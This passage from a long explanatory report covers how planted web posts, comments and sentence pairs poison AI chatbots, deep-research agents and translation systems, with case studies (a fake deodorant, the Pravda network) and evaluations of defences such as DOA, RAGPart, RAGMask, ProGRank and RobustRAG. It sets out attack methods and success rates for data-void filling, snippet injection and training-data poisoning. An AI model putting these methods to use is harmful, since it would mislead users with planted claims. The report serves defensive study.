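The posts on the other two topics mostly went uncited. Of the four tools aimed at English speakers (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's), only Perplexity cited a post on the opinion question, in 4 of 35 answers, and none cited the keyboard posts. DeepSeek cited no posts on any of the three topics all week. Alibaba's Qwen cited no posts on the made-up concept, the topic on which most tools were easiest to influence, but it cited posts on both other topics on the first day.

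Competition is a likely reason for the result on the opinion question, because people have written a lot about AI and programming jobs and the nine new articles had to displace many established pages. The keyboard result is harder to explain, because the keyboard was just as new to the web as the concept. The researchers asked whether it suited a particular use, how it compared with alternatives and whether to buy it, and pages about real keyboards may have answered those questions better. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, since the subject, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

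Besides the Cactus Gravity Protocol, the researchers posted about ten other invented subjects, including products, places, food and entertainment, with one article on each of three sites. For nine of them, at least one answer cited a post or contained a planted detail, while the tenth had no effect on any tool. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a planted detail.

All ten of those subjects were data voids by design. The opinion question was the only one of the three main topics that people had already discussed widely, and the posts had little effect there. The study therefore gives good evidence that ordinary posts can fill a void, but much less evidence that they can change answers about a well-covered subject. It did not test a real brand.

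The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. The researchers wrote matched pairs of articles about five little-known places. They put one article from each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site that the tools rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. On the other sites, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week.

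This seems to conflict with Germain's success on his own website. His site already existed, which may have helped search engines find the new page sooner. A blog that fails in one week might also succeed later. Liu and colleagues warn that their five cases do not show, in general, how much a page on one site counts relative to a page on another.

Deleting the posts did not immediately remove their effect. The researchers took down all 27 articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more. Citations fell, but Doubao continued to cite the deleted articles about the made-up concept until the end of the test. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), a study of invented brands in AI recommendations, altered saved search results rather than using the live web, partly because its researchers considered fake brands irreversible once search engines had indexed them.

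### Short comments on popular pages

An attacker can also add a comment to a page that tools already retrieve. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this at Cornell Tech on deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a report with citations (*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, 2026).

Different searches often return the same pages, so running many of them may not protect against a single bad page. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, and 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions about a product comparison. Anyone able to comment on such a page could reach people who phrase their questions quite differently.

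The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words to one page per topic, without posting anything online. The added words recommended an invented product, company or restaurant. In one example, a sentence added to a Reddit post recommended a restaurant called Sol Azteca for Mexican food near Austin. The agent's report then listed Sol Azteca alongside real restaurants as "highly recommended".

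| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that retrieved the planted text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Of those, reports that named the invented item | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| All reports that named the invented item | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row is the product of the first two, as in the formula above. The middle row, 38% to 51%, is the share of reports that mentioned the planted content in runs where the agent retrieved it. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes this range as the share of generated reports that cited the content. For someone choosing a restaurant, the relevant figure is the last row, 22% to 37%, because it covers all runs.

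Even these rates may be too high for short comments. The agents usually saw only a search snippet of about 25 words for each page, and the simulation always put the planted words into it. A real comment might not appear in the snippet. In a second test, the agents received whole Reddit threads, up to three of which ended with about 130 planted words. The invented item appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports, so the attack still worked in a more realistic setup, though it used longer text and more pages.

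Results also varied by topic. An invented roadside-assistance service appeared in most reports once an agent had retrieved it, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that the language model was less likely to treat an unknown currency as credible. Questions about supplements for building muscle or losing weight rarely led to the same user-written page twice, so the attacker had no good page to target. In a separate test of 460 other supplement questions, an invented compound appeared in 10% of the reports.

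All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results may not apply to current commercial tools. The researchers could not intercept searches by OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products, so they counted the products' citations instead. Pages on user-content sites made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's product and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's. OpenAI's product may therefore be much less exposed to this kind of attack, although it might read such pages without citing them.

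### The invented deodorant

In summer 2026, the marketer Deana Burke tested whether AI tools would recommend a deodorant that did not exist. She bought the domain Morrowen.com on July 2 for $11.25 and built a three-page website in about an hour, according to it-daily's *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*. She also published one post on the newsletter platform Substack, and deliberately used no fake reviews or paid coverage.

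After about three weeks, ChatGPT began recommending Morrowen, a fake deodorant brand. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reports that "ChatGPT and other LLMs" did so, sometimes ahead of brands in clinical trials. But according to Dataiads, an e-commerce marketing company, ChatGPT named Morrowen in all four answers to two very specific questions, while Claude and Gemini never named it. Dataiads also says that the established brand Native remained dominant on 13 broader questions.

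The more detailed account seems more likely to be right, though neither company ran the test. It also matches Liu and colleagues' results, in which posts worked best where they had little competition. A post about deodorant for an unusual skin complaint competes with few other pages, while one comparing the best-known brands competes with thousands.

Burke's test was an informal trial by one person, with one brand and apparently only four successful answers. It still helps interpret the failure of Liu and colleagues' self-hosted blog, because they stopped checking after a week and Morrowen took about three weeks. A new website may need longer than a post on a site the tools already use.

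According to Dataiads, ChatGPT took all its claims about the deodorant from the website's own text, but restated them in the voice of an independent adviser. A shopper who would be skeptical of a company's praise for its own product might trust the same praise from ChatGPT.

### Abuse outside experiments

Companies already sell this kind of influence as generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that AI tools will use it. Much of it is ordinary marketing and not necessarily false, but the same service can promote something that does not exist. Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote an invented medical-imaging method, and 28 minutes later the vendor had published 13 posts on five websites. Within another hour, Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its planted details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such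 services succeed.

In March 2026, a Chinese chatbot recommended a smart wristband called the Apollo 9, described as having "quantum-entanglement sensors" and "black hole-level battery life". According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), the wristband did not exist, and someone had deliberately published the nonsensical terms online.

In China, *GEOHunter* (2026) mapped a network of 3,755 accounts on three content platforms and traced citations by AI assistants back to it. The companies that run China's largest search engines and content platforms often run AI assistants too, which may make these platforms especially useful to promoters. In Liu and colleagues' data, 25.9% of Doubao's citations went to sites owned by its parent company, about 13 times the share those sites received from other tools.

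A data void can also open when a business closes. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went bust in January 2026 and was absorbed by the clothing company Next. People kept searching for the retailer's old website, and scammers built copies of it to attract them. Talk Android's *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results* reports that some of these copies appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results, and that some reportedly disappeared after OpenAI learned of them. Talk Android calls this AI poisoning, but the scammers may have been targeting people who use ordinary search engines and reached ChatGPT's users by accident.

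People have also tried to influence AI answers by posting on Reddit. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, the moderators of a Reddit forum about medical supplements recognised that this was happening there and changed how they moderated it. Nobody has reported how many of those posts appeared in AI answers.

Security companies have described more direct fraud. An August 2026 report from Netcraft describes phishing pages, and the September 2026 report "Dark Sourcery" describes false customer-support numbers. Such companies sell protection against the threats they count, so their figures need independent checks before anyone uses them to judge how common the fraud is. False support numbers are dangerous because callers cannot tell from a number who will answer, and those who want help with an account may expect to be asked for personal details.

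### The dispute over the Pravda network

The most contested case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites, so some researchers suspected that they were intended for AI systems.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it used a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request of the kind a propagandist might make. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of the 450 answers and linked directly to the network's articles in 56 of them.

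Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less repetition. They asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers, of which 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the Pravda sites. The chatbots tended to refer to these sites when reliable outlets had published little on the exact claim. The researchers concluded that gaps in information explained the references better than successful manipulation of the chatbots.

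The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard chose only claims the network had promoted, and two-thirds of its prompts either assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. Its 33% is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The academic study used fewer chatbots and only 13 questions, so a different selection could have changed its result considerably.

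A newer test supports the idea that wording matters. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reported that about 18% of chatbot answers to its questions on the war in Ukraine cited sources linked to the Russian state. Loaded questions produced such citations more often than neutral ones. The 18% figure can't settle the dispute because the test covered Russian state media as well as sites like those in the Pravda network.

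The explanations are also partly compatible. A network that publishes enough articles about enough obscure claims will fill some data voids, whether or not anyone meant to target a particular chatbot. Alyukov and colleagues' evidence counts against the idea that the network has changed how chatbots answer questions about Russia in general, but it does not rule out deliberate publishing to fill the gaps. The size of the problem depends on how often people ask about claims that only such sites cover, and the companies with records of real queries have not published them.

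## What protects the data a translation system learns from?

A developer can keep a planted translation out of the training data, outnumber it with correct ones during training, or catch it in the finished system. Most of these defences work better for common words than for rare names.

### Controlling the sources

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners published guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI systems, announced in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). According to CADE's summary, *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the agencies recommend tracking where data comes from, requiring certification from the companies that supply it, and checking files with cryptographic hashes.

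A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character changes the hash. The maintainer of a dataset publishes a hash for each item. Anyone who later downloads an item recomputes its hash and discards the item if the two don't match. If an attacker buys a lapsed domain and replaces its content, this check keeps the new content out of the downloaded dataset.

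Hash checks also discard a lot of harmless material. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reports on a dataset that listed 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The other 1.8 million had changed, though resizing an image is enough to change its hash. Web pages change often too, so the same check on live pages would probably discard much good text. Hashes also protect data only if developers check them. Two older image datasets came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset verified them.

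A matching hash shows only that the content is the same as when somebody computed the hash. If the bus company's page contained "unsafe Ostwik ferry" from the start, it would pass every check.

For Wikipedia, the same paper proposes copying the articles for each snapshot in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place all day to be sure of getting it in. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so the researchers estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles, as long as the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from other accounts. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors make about half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day rather than five minutes would cut the vandalism that gets through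 by a factor of five. Small editions with few editors would benefit less from either change.

Common Crawl has no editors and no trusted reference copy. The paper suggests that developers could accept only content that appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to publish on many sites. But for translations, this rule would also discard correct pairs for a rare name, which may appear on only one or two sites. Using only vetted sites would similarly discard most of the mined web text that makes collections like ParaCrawl useful.

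Keeping records of origin takes less work. A developer who stores the web address and crawl date with every sentence pair can later remove everything from a bad site, and can see when a single site supplies nearly all the examples of a name. The records don't block any text from entering the data.

### Filtering sentence pairs

The usual filters do little against a single changed word. A language identifier estimates what language a sentence is in, so it classifies both "help refugees" and "stop refugees" as English. In filtering tests by Wang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, embedding similarity and Bicleaner did little better at separating planted pairs from genuine ones.

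Xu and colleagues suggest developing filters that detect small mismatches in meaning, and checking names separately. Software could use word lists to find unusual words next to names, especially rare and insulting ones, and exclude the suspicious sentence pairs. This takes little computation, but a list of insults would miss "wholesome cigarette", and positive toxins worked about as well as negative ones in their experiments. The software would also remove honest criticism unless it first checked whether the German sentence contained a matching word.

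English-only text has no original to check it against. *Putting words into the system's mouth* considers using sentiment analysers, language models and grammar checkers to find planted sentences, but doubts that any of them could do so precisely, especially when the developer doesn't know which name the attacker has chosen.

### Looking for a repeated odd phrase

Wang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, developed a filter called DOA ("Detect Outlier Alignment") that doesn't need to know the name. It relies on the attacker repeating the same false translation many times, and on inserted words often making a sentence less natural.

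The software first matches words across the training set and extracts phrase pairs, much as the older translation systems did to build a phrase table. It might pair "Ostwik-Fähre" with "unsafe Ostwik ferry". For each phrase pair that occurs more than ten times, it takes a sample of the English sentences and tries deleting each word of the phrase, deleting the whole phrase, and substituting the most common alternative translation. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, scores how natural each sentence is before and after the edit. If an edit clearly improves most of the sample (80% or 90%, depending on the kind of edit), the software deletes every sentence pair containing that phrase pair.

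The researchers tested DOA on translation systems trained on transcribed talks. The table gives their average results for German-to-English translation when the toxin was a single word.

| Attack | Planted examples found | Share of deletions that were planted | Attack success without DOA | With DOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word added in sentence pairs | 78.1% | 37.0% | 89.1% | 20.0% |
| Word replaced in sentence pairs | 11.5% | 5.5% | 57.9% | 40.5% |
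| Word added in English-only text | 69.5% | 24.4% | 34.1% | 5.2% |
| Smuggling | 78.0% | 24.6% | 63.8% | 10.7% |

Most of the sentences that DOA deleted were clean, but they were too few to affect the BLEU score. The number was around 300 for the replacement attack, which had the highest share of false alarms.

DOA found few of the replaced words because a sentence about stopping refugees is roughly as natural as one about helping them. It also did worse on Czech-to-English translation, where it found 49.2% of the added words and smuggling still succeeded 32.3% of the time. The abstract says DOA reduced attack success by up to 89%, but this figure comes from an attack that added the same stock phrase wherever a nonsense word appeared.

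The averages also hide large differences between triggers. When the toxin was a longer phrase, the attack still succeeded 41.3% of the time after filtering. The paper attributes this to two of its eight triggers, "vaccine" and "immigrant", and reports success of around zero on the others. But two triggers out of eight could raise the average to 25% at most, so DOA must have missed some of the others as well.

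The minimum of ten occurrences is a problem for rare names, since Xu and colleagues found that the attack's success for "help refugees" rose fastest between 2 and 16 poison instances. The researchers chose this minimum partly because scoring so many sentences is slow. A developer could lower it for names alone. DOA also needs a good language model for the target language, which many small languages lack.

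### Comparing with a second translation

A newer filter compares each translation in the training data with a reference version produced by a small, separately trained translator. It divides the training translation into short pieces and flags the whole translation if any piece shares fewer than 10% of its two-word sequences with the reference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the filter in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, using Chinese–English data for fine-tuning Llama 2, an open language model.

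This first step also flagged 11% to 14% of the clean data in the full talks collection, so a second step groups the flagged translations by their vocabulary. Planted translations form tight groups because they repeat the same words. The software keeps the loosest group and deletes the rest.

In the main translation tests, the filter found 96% to 99.8% of the planted examples with no false alarms, and the attack success rate fell from 80–92% to zero. But when Chen and colleagues ran the filter on data with nothing planted in it, it deleted 4.74% of one collection and 0.04% of another, probably because its second step treats all but one of the groups as planted.

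The attacks in this study were also much easier to detect than a false adjective, because they added a whole sentence, such as "Get out of my way!", to 1% to 5% of the training examples. In Xu and colleagues' small system, an attack worked with 0.008% of the training examples poisoned. The filter would keep a planted translation that adds only a false adjective. Suppose the reference translation is "The Ostwik ferry leaves at nine." and the planted one is "The unsafe Ostwik ferry leaves at nine." Counting the full stop as a word, five of the planted translation's seven two-word sequences match the reference. That is 71%, far above the 10% cut-off.

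A second translation provides a version of the sentence that the attacker probably didn't influence. A large language model might use it for a finer comparison, checking whether every English word has a basis in the German. No one seems to have published a test of such a filter on planted sentence pairs. Running one on tens of millions of pairs would be expensive, but running it only on pairs that mention certain names would cost much less.

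### Outweighing the planted text

If planted pairs get past the filters, correct ones can still outnumber them. Xu and colleagues recommend adding verified correct translations of terms that an attacker is likely to choose. The more of these there are, the more planted pairs the attacker needs.

The developer has to know which terms need protection and pay someone to write or check the examples, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge would be costly. The developer also has to guess how large an attack might be, because a fixed ratio of correct to planted examples isn't enough.

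Developers can also repeat trusted parallel data during training, so that English-only text has less influence. *Putting words into the system's mouth* tested this against 1,024 planted sentences about "dopey" Albert Einstein. In the small system, enough repetition gave partial protection but lowered translation quality by more than 2 BLEU points. The researchers attribute this drop mainly to a difference in subject matter, since the parallel data came from talks and the test used news. Repetition still reduced quality less than giving up back-translation did.

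In the larger system, repeating the parallel data eight times stopped the injection attack completely, but smuggling still succeeded 43% of the time. The parallel data mentioned Einstein 109 times, and the English-only text had another 615 ordinary mentions. Repetition raised the 109 to 872, which reduced planted sentences from 59% of all mentions to 41%.

Repetition only multiplies the correct examples that the trusted data already contains. A name that appears there three times gets 24 examples, and a name that never appears gets none. If the developer repeats all the parallel data, including pairs mined from the web, any planted pairs among them multiply too.

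### Clean fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data can remove a false translation that a system has learned. Xu and colleagues trained systems on the talks with between 2 and 8,192 poison instances for "immigrant", then fine-tuned them on news commentaries with between 2 and 1,024 correct examples. Afterwards the systems produced "illegal immigrant" at most 3% of the time, and for most numbers of correct examples they almost never produced it.

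These rates are averages over all the poisoning levels, including attacks too small to have worked, so the rates may have been higher for the largest attacks. With four or fewer correct examples, the rate was low partly because the systems could no longer produce even the word "immigrant". The rate was 3% with eight correct examples, when the systems could produce the word again but still sometimes produced the false phrase. With 16 or more, the correct translation gradually replaced the false one.

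Fine-tuning has this effect because it adjusts the same parameters to fit the new examples, and nothing in those examples rewards the system for keeping what it learned before. The system loses correct translations in the same way as false ones, so verified examples from the first round give little protection if the fine-tuning data contains planted pairs.

A developer should therefore put verified examples in the last round of training and check that round's data most carefully. Xu and colleagues advise people who fine-tune a system from a supplier they don't fully trust to include enough correct examples of any sensitive phrase, and to take particular care with terms that are rare but not absent.

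Fine-tuning on clean data requires a good collection of translations in the right subject area. Xu and colleagues' result may also depend on how much fine-tuning the developer does. Their second dataset was almost twice as large as the first. A short round of fine-tuning would probably erase less of the planted text's effect, especially for a name that never appears in the new data.

### Testing names in the finished system

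Ordinary quality checks are unlikely to reveal a planted translation. BLEU scores barely changed in most of the attacks, and human ratings can miss planted translations too. In Wang and colleagues' study, native speakers rated 50 translations from English into Malay and 50 into Indonesian on a ten-point scale. The poisoned system averaged 7.6 for accuracy in Malay and 7.1 in Indonesian, compared with 7.7 and 7.4 for a clean system.

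A developer can check for the problem before each release by translating real sentences that contain names and sensitive phrases from a list kept for this purpose. Wang and colleagues' test, which used 100 Wikipedia sentences per trigger, is a useful model. If an attack changes 5% of the translations of a name, a test of 100 sentences has a 99% chance of producing at least one false translation, and if it changes 1%, the chance is 63%.

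Unlike the researchers, a developer wouldn't know which toxin to look for. Software could instead flag English words that appear next to the name unusually often, or that were missing from the previous version's translations. This takes little computation, but someone has to read what the software flags, and the test misses attacks on names that aren't on the list.

### An audit for the Ostwik ferry

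Suppose a developer wants to know whether planted text could make its German-to-English system mistranslate the name of the Ostwik ferry. The developer first counts the correct examples of the name in the training data and finds three.

The bus company could publish 90 sentences about the ferry on an ordinary travel site. At the average pass rate in Xu and colleagues' mining test, about 32 of them would reach the training data as false pairs. In their small system, attacks with 32 poison instances succeeded at least 65% of the time when there were no correct examples. Three correct examples would probably offer little protection. The table compares the ferry with the word "immigrant" in their full-size system.

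| | Ostwik ferry | "Immigrant" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct examples | 3 | 6,356 |
| Planted pairs in a plausible attack | 32 | 2,048 |
| Sentences the attacker has to publish | about 90 | about 5,800 |
| Attack success rate | roughly 65%, if the small system is a guide | 53% |
| Pairs a person would have to read to check them all | 35 | 8,404 |

The developer should start by testing the current system, which takes almost no effort. Few real sentences mention the ferry, so the developer can make test sentences by putting its name into sentences about other ferries. If the attack works 65% of the time, there is about a 0.5% chance that five test sentences will all be translated correctly.

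Whatever the result, someone who knows both languages can read all 35 pairs in a few minutes and delete the false ones. The records of origin would also show that 32 of the pairs came from one website. Reading every pair is the best use of money for a name this rare, because it can catch replaced words as well as added ones. DOA might also catch the phrase, since it occurs more than ten times, but the developer would have to run a language model over much of the training set.

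Deleting the false pairs protects only the next system the developer trains. To repair the current one, a translator could write about 128 varied, correct sentence pairs about the ferry, and the developer could include them in a final round of fine-tuning. Writing them would probably take one or two days. If the bus company's pages added another 32 false pairs to that round, the correct pairs would outnumber them four to one. Repeating the parallel data eight times would be a poor choice here, because it would turn 3 correct pairs and 32 false ones into 24 and 256.

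For "immigrant", another 128 correct examples would make little difference, and reading 8,404 pairs would take days. The developer would do better to spend the money on automatic filters and on checking whether a few websites supply an unusual share of the examples.

No developer can do all this by hand for every name, but software can count each name's examples and list the names that have only a few dozen, mostly from a single website, so that a person can read those pairs first.

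## What protects search and the answers built on it?

Most defences for search look for signs that somebody engineered a passage's wording. They stop many of the attacks described in research papers, but a plainly worded false statement, like the bus company's claim about the failed inspection, has few of these signs. To catch such a statement, a search tool has to compare different sources and consider who published them.

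### Filtering out gibberish

The simplest filter removes text with high perplexity, which means the text is unpredictable. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary documents from the Natural Questions collection had a perplexity of 143. Adding words optimised to fool the retrieval model Contriever raised it to 989, so a filter would catch those documents easily.

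Pasting the query into a document lowered its perplexity to 119, and having a trained language model rewrite the document lowered it to 74. A perplexity filter strict enough to remove the rewritten documents would remove the unaltered ones first.

### Splitting and masking documents

Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed two defences that use only the retriever. RAGPart relies on the fact that part of a document usually has an embedding similar to that of the whole. In the main version, the software cuts each document into five fragments, computes an embedding for each, and averages the embeddings of every possible group of three, giving ten averages per document. For each query, it runs ten searches, one per grouping, and keeps the documents that appear most often.

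Suppose an attacker's crafted words are in two of the five fragments. Three of the ten groups include both, six include one, and one includes neither. If averaging with two clean fragments cancels the effect of one crafted fragment, only three of the ten searches should return the document. If the software joined the text of the fragments before computing the embedding, the crafted words could affect nine of the ten searches. The argument fails if the crafted words are in three fragments, because seven groups then include at least two of those fragments.

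RAGMask checks the documents the retriever has already picked. It hides a few words at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the query. If hiding some words lowers the score by more than a set amount, RAGMask leaves them out. It then ranks the documents again using the remaining text.

To test both methods, the researchers altered irrelevant documents so that retrievers would return them. They used Natural Questions and FiQA, a collection of about 58,000 documents on finance. The table covers the attack in which a language model rewrites the document. Its figures are averages across four retrievers, calculated from the paper's results. An attack succeeds if the retriever returns at least one altered document. An honest search succeeds if the retriever returns at least one relevant document.

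| Collection | Defence | Attack success | Success of honest searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 80% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | RAGPart | 5% | 49% |
| Natural Questions | RAGMask | 7% | 61% |
| FiQA | None | 90% | 59% |
| FiQA | RAGPart | 9% | 39% |
| FiQA | RAGMask | 6% | 44% |

RAGPart lost a third of the successful honest searches and RAGMask lost between 18% and 25%, although according to the abstract the defences preserve performance when there is no attack. One likely reason for RAGMask's losses is that honest pages also depend on a few words for their scores. Hiding "Ostwik" in the ferry's timetable would sharply lower the timetable's score for a question about the Ostwik ferry, so RAGMask might remove the word that makes the page relevant.

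Better settings could reduce this drawback. In another test on FiQA, RAGMask hid 25 tokens at a time and allowed larger drops in the score. Attack success fell from 95% to 9%, while success on ordinary searches fell only from 74% to 71%. A developer would have to find such settings without knowing which attack to expect. The paper also lists different mask lengths for the two RAGMask columns in its main results, so the benefits and drawbacks in the table may not come from the same settings.

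RAGPart does most of its computation before the search, but it needs ten embeddings for every document. RAGMask works during the search. If it hides ten tokens at a time, it has to run the encoder 50 times to check one 500-token document.

Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop a document that says the capital of France is Berlin. The bus company's claim about the ferry is the same kind of statement.

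### Testing how stable a score is

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) looks for passages whose high scores depend on a few fragile features. It compares each passage with the query 20 times, slightly disturbing the comparison each time by hiding random words in the passage and switching off random parts of the encoder. For each comparison, it calculates a gradient, which shows how the score would respond to small changes in some of the encoder's parameters.

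If the score comes from the passage as a whole, the 20 gradients should be similar. If it depends on a few crafted words, the gradients should vary with whether those words are hidden. The software measures their agreement as

consistency = length of the average gradient / root-mean-square length of the gradients

Identical gradients have a consistency of 1. Twenty gradients of equal length at right angles to each other have a consistency of 1/√20, or about 0.22. The software subtracts a penalty of −log(consistency) from the passage's score. This penalty is 0 for the identical gradients and about 1.5 for the twenty at right angles. The software subtracts a second penalty when some gradients are far from the average. Both penalties count for more in passages with high original scores, since passages with low scores would not reach the top results anyway.

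The researchers tested ProGRank against three published attacks, using 100 questions from each of three collections. A language model answered each question from the top five passages, and a second model judged whether the answer was the attacker's. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without ProGRank, then with it. The last column uses a different quality measure for each collection, so its figures are comparable only within a row.

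| Collection | Attack success | Correct answers under attack | Answer quality with nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 91% → 0% | 1% → 39% | 0.440 → 0.304 |
| Natural Questions | 76% → 0% | 17% → 38% | 0.175 → 0.225 |
| MS MARCO | 89% → 0% | 8% → 45% | 0.235 → 0.202 |

Even when the attack success rate was zero, more than half of the system's answers were still not correct by the researchers' measure. ProGRank also reduced answer quality on HotpotQA by 31% when there was no attack. The gain on Natural Questions may be due to chance, because the results varied a lot.

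The zeros should be read with some caution. Each question had only 50 genuine passages competing with the planted ones, far fewer than in a real collection. A second count, based on matching words, gives an average attack success of 3.3% on MS MARCO, even though the three results it averages are 0%, 1.1% and 0%.

ProGRank took an average of 4.7 seconds per query. GRADA, another reranking method in the same test, took 0.9 seconds and kept attack success between 3% and 8%. It might be a reasonable choice for a busy search tool, although it reduced answer quality on HotpotQA more than ProGRank did.

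### Answering from each passage separately

Other defences limit how much planted passages can affect the answer once they get through. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such defence, RobustRAG, which uses an isolate-then-aggregate approach.

An ordinary RAG tool gives the language model all the passages together, so one planted passage can affect how the model uses the others. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, or return "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help, so a planted passage can change only the answer that comes from it. The software then combines the answers.

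When a question has a fixed list of possible answers, the software can take a vote. Suppose a traveller asks whether the Ostwik ferry passed its last inspection, and the software retrieves ten passages, including three from the bus company.

| Honest coverage | "Passed" | "Failed" | "I don't know" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 7 honest passages address the question | 7 | 3 | 0 | "Passed" |
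| Only 2 honest passages address it | 2 | 3 | 5 | "Failed" |

Three planted passages can add at most three votes to a false answer. More generally, if an attacker controls k′ passages, the correct answer is certain to win when

votes for the correct answer − votes for its closest rival > k′

counting only the votes from honest passages. In the first case the lead is 7, which is more than 3. In the second it is 2, so the guarantee fails and the false answer wins. Withstanding three planted passages takes at least four honest ones that agree.

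This guarantee holds however the attacker writes the passages, even if the attacker knows exactly how the tool works. Xiang and colleagues measured how often it applied, using ten passages from Google Search for each question and assuming that one was planted. They could guarantee a correct answer 69% to 71% of the time on multiple-choice questions, 31% to 38% on questions about recent news that called for short written answers, and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions.

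The defence also worked against a real attack. When one of the ten passages was a planted one from PoisonedRAG, attack success on the news questions fell from 80% to between 11% and 15% for one language model. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary RAG tool. When there was no attack, short answers lost at most 7 percentage points of accuracy, and in some cases gained slightly. Longer answers lost more quality. For one model, the quality score for short biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100.

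### Combining free-form answers

A simple vote doesn't work for free-form answers, because "it passed" and "the boat passed its inspection in May" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and discards those that appear in too few answers. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

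For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set the minimum number of appearances at

min(0.2 × n, 3)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". With ten answers, a keyword has to appear at least twice. This removes a word that comes from only one planted passage, but three planted passages would get "failed" through even if seven honest ones said "passed". The model would then see both words, in alphabetical order, without knowing how many passages supported each.

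When only five passages address the question, the minimum falls to one, so every keyword gets through. A developer can raise the minimum, but this also removes more useful words from genuine passages.

### Why a data void breaks the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the number of planted passages stays below a cap. Xiang and colleagues focus on one planted passage in ten, arguing that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results of a trusted search engine. That assumption is reasonable for a question about the world's highest mountain, which thousands of genuine pages answer. With five planted passages in ten, none of their answers kept a guarantee.

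In a data void, even a few planted pages can outnumber the honest ones. If only one of the three honest pages about the Ostwik ferry mentions the inspection, two planted pages are enough to win the vote. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the problem cannot be solved at the answering stage unless useful honest passages outnumber planted ones. Otherwise, even a person could not find the right answer from the passages alone.

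Newer work makes similar assumptions. *PRA-RAG* (2026) proposes another provable way of combining passages, and its default test plants one of the eight retrieved passages (20%, rounded down).

Pathmanathan and colleagues object that RobustRAG needs many passages that each contain a complete answer, and that running a language model on every passage takes too much computation. The first objection is sound, because Xiang and colleagues did not test RobustRAG on questions that require facts from several passages. The second seems overstated, at least for response time, since each run reads only one short passage and the measured delays were moderate.

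### Attacks adapted to a defence

Researchers often test a new defence against older attacks, whose designers knew nothing about it. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. Chunking and reranking, for example, stopped most older attacks but not the one that Nie and colleagues designed with these steps in mind. Xiang and colleagues wanted a provable guarantee partly because adapted attacks have defeated many defences that at first looked effective.

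*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two clustering filters limited the PoisonedRAG attack to a 2% to 3% success rate on HotpotQA, but the paper's new attack succeeded against the same filters 26% to 38% of the time.

Yin and colleagues tested attacks adapted to their defence, ProGRank. These attacks succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time on average. This is encouraging, but the same team designed the attacks, and outsiders may find more effective ones.

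A low success rate can also mean that the attacker made little effort. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests, an attack on one undefended retriever succeeded 16% of the time after 30 rounds of optimisation and 90% after 100. RAGPart and RAGMask held the 100-round attack to 2% or less, so their low rates were not due to a weak attack. However, the attacker had optimised it against a retriever with no defence.

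Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that adapting an attack to RAGPart would be hard, because a crafted fragment would need an unusually long vector to dominate the average. Ben-Tov and Sharif's results on Contriever suggest that attackers can produce such vectors for some retrievers. Developers could counter this by scaling all fragment vectors to the same length before averaging.

### Counting origins instead of pages

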